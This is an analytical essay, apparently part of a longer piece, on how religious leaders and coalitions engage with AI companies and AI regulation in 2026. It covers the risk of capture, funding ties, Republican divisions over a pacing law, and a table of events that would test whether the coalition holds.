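AI companies have been courting the same religious leaders. In spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI sent people to New York for the first meeting of the Faith-AI Covenant, which aims to agree on ethical principles for AI. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities convened the meeting in partnership with Joanna Shields, chief executive of the technology firm Precognition, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable*. The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice* reports that the alliance began in 2018 with work on extremism, trafficking and child protection, and that it planned more meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. The Covenant is meant to guide the companies, and its organisers have made no known request to legislators.

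Anthropic has done the most on its own initiative. *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that religious and ethical leaders helped the company write the "constitution" that sets out how its Claude models should behave. Deseret News (2026) adds that it held a series of meetings on how models could draw on different wisdom traditions. Chloe Lubinski, an Anthropic employee and Christian spiritual director, led a discussion at a Christian event on how to respond to AI with courage instead of fear.

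Contact with AI developers can help religious leaders. A bishop who admits he knows little about technology can learn about the dangers of AI from the people who build it, who know them best. Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic ethicist on a Vatican working group, told Christian that the judgement of those closest to the technology deserves great respect. Clergy may also improve how chatbots talk to grieving or suicidal people, which is worth doing even if it has no effect on catastrophic risk.

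The danger is capture, in which people who ought to hold a company to account come to see matters as the company does. This can happen without bribery. The company issues the invitations, so it tends to choose the subject. Discussing what values a model should have presupposes that the company will build it, and clergy who spend a year on that question may never ask whether the company should delay the next model. They may also grow reluctant to criticise people who have listened to them politely.

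Advocates of regulation were sceptical of the New York meeting, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026), some experts doubted that religious advice could so easily make AI moral. Camosy (2026) took a warmer view in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, arguing that many people in the AI laboratories share the Catholic Church's vision of humanity. He may be right, but well-meaning employees work under competitive pressure, as the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* said of themselves, so their good intentions are a poor reason to ask less of their employers.

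There is little evidence so far that technology firms have captured the coalitions. The bishops went to lobby Congress straight after a committee meeting where they heard from technology firms. The Rome red line is stricter than anything in Amodei's plan.

When clergy agree with a company that wants limits on itself, their agreement doesn't show whether they are independent of it, because a pastor might support Amodei's waiting period out of deference or after careful thought. It would be better evidence if they asked for something that the friendliest company resists. For example, Amodei opposes a general pause, so a group that had worked closely with Anthropic and still called for one would show its independence.

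### Signatures and the people behind them

Creation care failed partly because it could convene leaders but not mobilise followers. The AI coalitions have the same weakness, and they are smaller than the number of letters suggests, because the same people keep signing them. Kim and Salguero signed both the Rome statement and the letter of the 43. Toscano signed that letter and helps run the Faith Family Technology network. Green also signed it and sits on the steering committee for the church and mosque curricula, alongside a member of the Alliance for Secure AI. A few well-connected people can draft a bill or place a story, but they don't have enough voters behind them to threaten a senator in a primary.

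AI, unlike creation care, has drawn interest from congregations. Joel Hunter's staff avoided mentioning climate change. By contrast, *AI Has a God Problem*, a *Wall Street Journal* article (Higgins, 2026), describes Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina who preached on AI because his congregation of about 150 kept asking about it. Hutchinson said he had heard more anxiety about AI than about anything else in some 50 years of preaching. Michael Grayston, a pastor in Texas who became the founding voice of Faith Leaders for Secure AI, has led a discussion at his church about teenagers and AI companions.

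Anxiety about AI does not automatically become political pressure. Hutchinson began his sermon with the Book of Revelation and told the congregation that "AI wants to be God." Some listeners may call their senator, while others may decide that prophecy is being fulfilled and a law would make no difference. Robin Veldman's interviews suggest that such fatalism may be rarer than the sermon implies, but she was asking about a danger that most of her interviewees doubted.

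### Who pays

Opponents of the evangelical climate campaign used its funders against it. The Future of Life Institute, a secular funder, also has a large part in religious work on AI. It organised the Statement on Superintelligence, pays for the church and mosque curricula, and passed Moore and Rodriguez's letter to journalists. A critic who wanted to present religious concern about AI as the project of outsiders would start with these ties, then look for anything else the institute or its donors support that conservative Christians reject.

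The bishops are much less exposed because their task force belongs to a permanent church body and does not depend on a grant. The Latter-day Saints also have ample resources. Liberty Counsel and the Ethics and Public Policy Center raise money from conservatives, so their leaders' signatures are harder to dismiss as bought by a liberal foundation.

Funding for faith-based work on AI also has a different purpose. Some of it pays for small-group curricula, a modest investment in the kind of movement-building that Jim Ball said foundations seldom funded. It will take years to learn whether the curricula produce activists or only better-informed churchgoers, and AI may develop too quickly to allow that much time.

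### The party and the companies

A pacing law would threaten companies and investors, some of them close to Trump, who became important to the Republican Party more recently than coal and oil did. It would also upset people who depend on the AI boom for jobs or savings. Evangelical leaders who supported such a law against the president's wishes could expect the same treatment from their allies that Cizik received from his.

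But the party is more divided over AI than it ever was over the carbon limit. Bannon and Beck both signed the call for a prohibition, and Hawley has worked with religious groups on a bill. Littlejohn told Chow that more conservative Christians were noticing that they disagreed with the administration's enthusiasm for speed. "The really big battle was coming over AI," he said. Some technology investors have made it easier to break with the administration. Andrea Sparks, who campaigns against online child exploitation in Texas, said that Peter Thiel's remarks linking regulation to the Antichrist "blew my mind."

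These allies have mostly opposed measures, such as an override of state laws. Bannon's supporters dislike the large technology companies, and many would welcome restraints on them. They are less certain to accept inspections agreed with Beijing, or a waiting period that seemed to favor China. A coalition against Silicon Valley could therefore split if a proposal involved another country.

Unusually, some of the companies in this debate are asking for limits. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all called for AI development to slow. This makes the danger harder to deny, but it may not help much in Congress. Several energy companies were ahead of the government on climate change in 2006, and the carbon bill still failed. Support from the leading firms can even count against a proposal, and David Sacks has already called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. A pastor who backs the plan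 will have to explain why it would not simply serve the large companies that want it.

### Religious opponents

No religious group has yet offered believers a rival statement on AI in the language of stewardship, as the Cornwall Alliance did on climate change. Someone could write one just by combining existing arguments, including Gloo's claim of a duty to build, Thiel's lectures and the warnings about a century run on China's rules.

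The lack of organised opposition so far should give the coalition little reassurance. Calvin Beisner started his alliance only a few months before the climate initiative launched, and opponents had little reason to organise until a law looked possible. No pacing law has come close to passing, so opponents may not have needed to organise yet.

The coalition starts from a better position with Christian media than creation care did when James Dobson was attacking it on the radio. In September 2026 the Christian Broadcasting Network, whose audience is largely conservative, ran CBN News' *Gambling with Our Lives* (2026), which reported that AI executives agreed the technology was developing dangerously fast and that leaders of both parties were promising to look harder at its dangers. In the same week Russell Moore, who once held Richard Land's old job at the Southern Baptist policy office, published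 *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (2026) in *Christianity Today*. He asked why nobody seemed to care that the chief executives thought their systems were almost beyond human control.

Kim, the coalition's best-known evangelical, is also harder to dislodge than Cizik was. Cizik was an NAE employee speaking on a subject where it had no position. Kim is the association's president, and it publicises his work on AI. Opponents would have to persuade the board or member denominations to disown him. That is possible, since the association backed away from climate change under similar pressure in 2006. The NAE could keep its five principles on AI and say nothing about a waiting period.

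Nobody yet knows how much support a prominent evangelical would lose by attacking Kim or the bishops over AI. Dobson lost little by attacking Cizik. Most churchgoers are uneasy about AI, so a critic today might lose more, but that depends on whether the critic defends the companies or warns about China.

### Harms that families can see

Climate change seemed remote to many evangelicals, but the AI harms that churches discuss most affect families and jobs directly. Father Michael Baggot, a Catholic professor who advises a religious chatbot company, has counselled Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide in 2024 after becoming romantically obsessed with a chatbot. Parents do not need a scientific consensus to worry about a child who confides in a chatbot, and workers can see when an employer replaces them with AI.

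Catastrophic AI risk is as abstract as climate change was in 2006, perhaps more so, because it has no past examples on the same scale. Most Americans tell pollsters they worry about it, but the worry may be shallow. The coalition's arguments about children apply to catastrophic risk only if someone makes the connection.

One argument rests on trust. A company that could not foresee how a chatbot would affect a lonely teenager may also fail to foresee what a far more capable system will do, so it should have to show that the new system is safe before building on it. This is a reasonable inference about the company's foresight, but the two failures have different causes, and a company could be good at preventing one and bad at preventing the other. The argument is useful in practice because a parent who distrusts the company already accepts that it failed to foresee the chatbot's effects.

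Without such a bridge, the visible harms could draw attention away from the larger one. Congress could pass a law on AI companions, the companies could accept it, and many churches would feel they had won. Peter Illyn saw busy pastors face a similar temptation over climate change.

### Events that would test the coalition

Each of these events would force religious leaders to choose between positions that they can now hold together.

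| Event | Sign that the coalition is holding | Sign that it is splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Trump opposes a bill that would make companies wait before using a much stronger model | Kim and other conservative signers back the bill by name | They say that Christians may disagree, or ask for their names back |
| Congress passes a law on children and chatbots | The Faith Family Technology network turns to the most capable models | Its members declare victory and move to another issue |
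| A Chinese laboratory takes the lead | Signers of the Rome statement repeat the red line and ask for joint limits | They add that America must build superintelligence first |
| A religious group publishes a rival statement on AI | Clergy who signed earlier statements answer it publicly | Signers stay silent, as the megachurch pastors did in 2006 |
| A company that has favoured pacing changes its mind | Clergy who advised it criticise the change | They adopt its new reasons |

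The new Democratic majorities in Congress may soon write the first serious pacing bill. Conservative Christians would then face a proposal from the other party, as they did with the carbon bill in 2009. A Republican sponsor such as Hawley would make it much easier for them to stay in the coalition, and Trump's support would make it easier still.

Smaller signs of whether the coalitions can withstand opposition should appear before any vote. The bishops could ask every parish to preach on a particular bill, which they never did with their letter on nuclear weapons. Faith Leaders for Secure AI could start asking its members to act and see how many stay. The NAE's denominations may be the best place to look for trouble, because Beisner's allies pressured them in 2006, before the climate campaign had launched.
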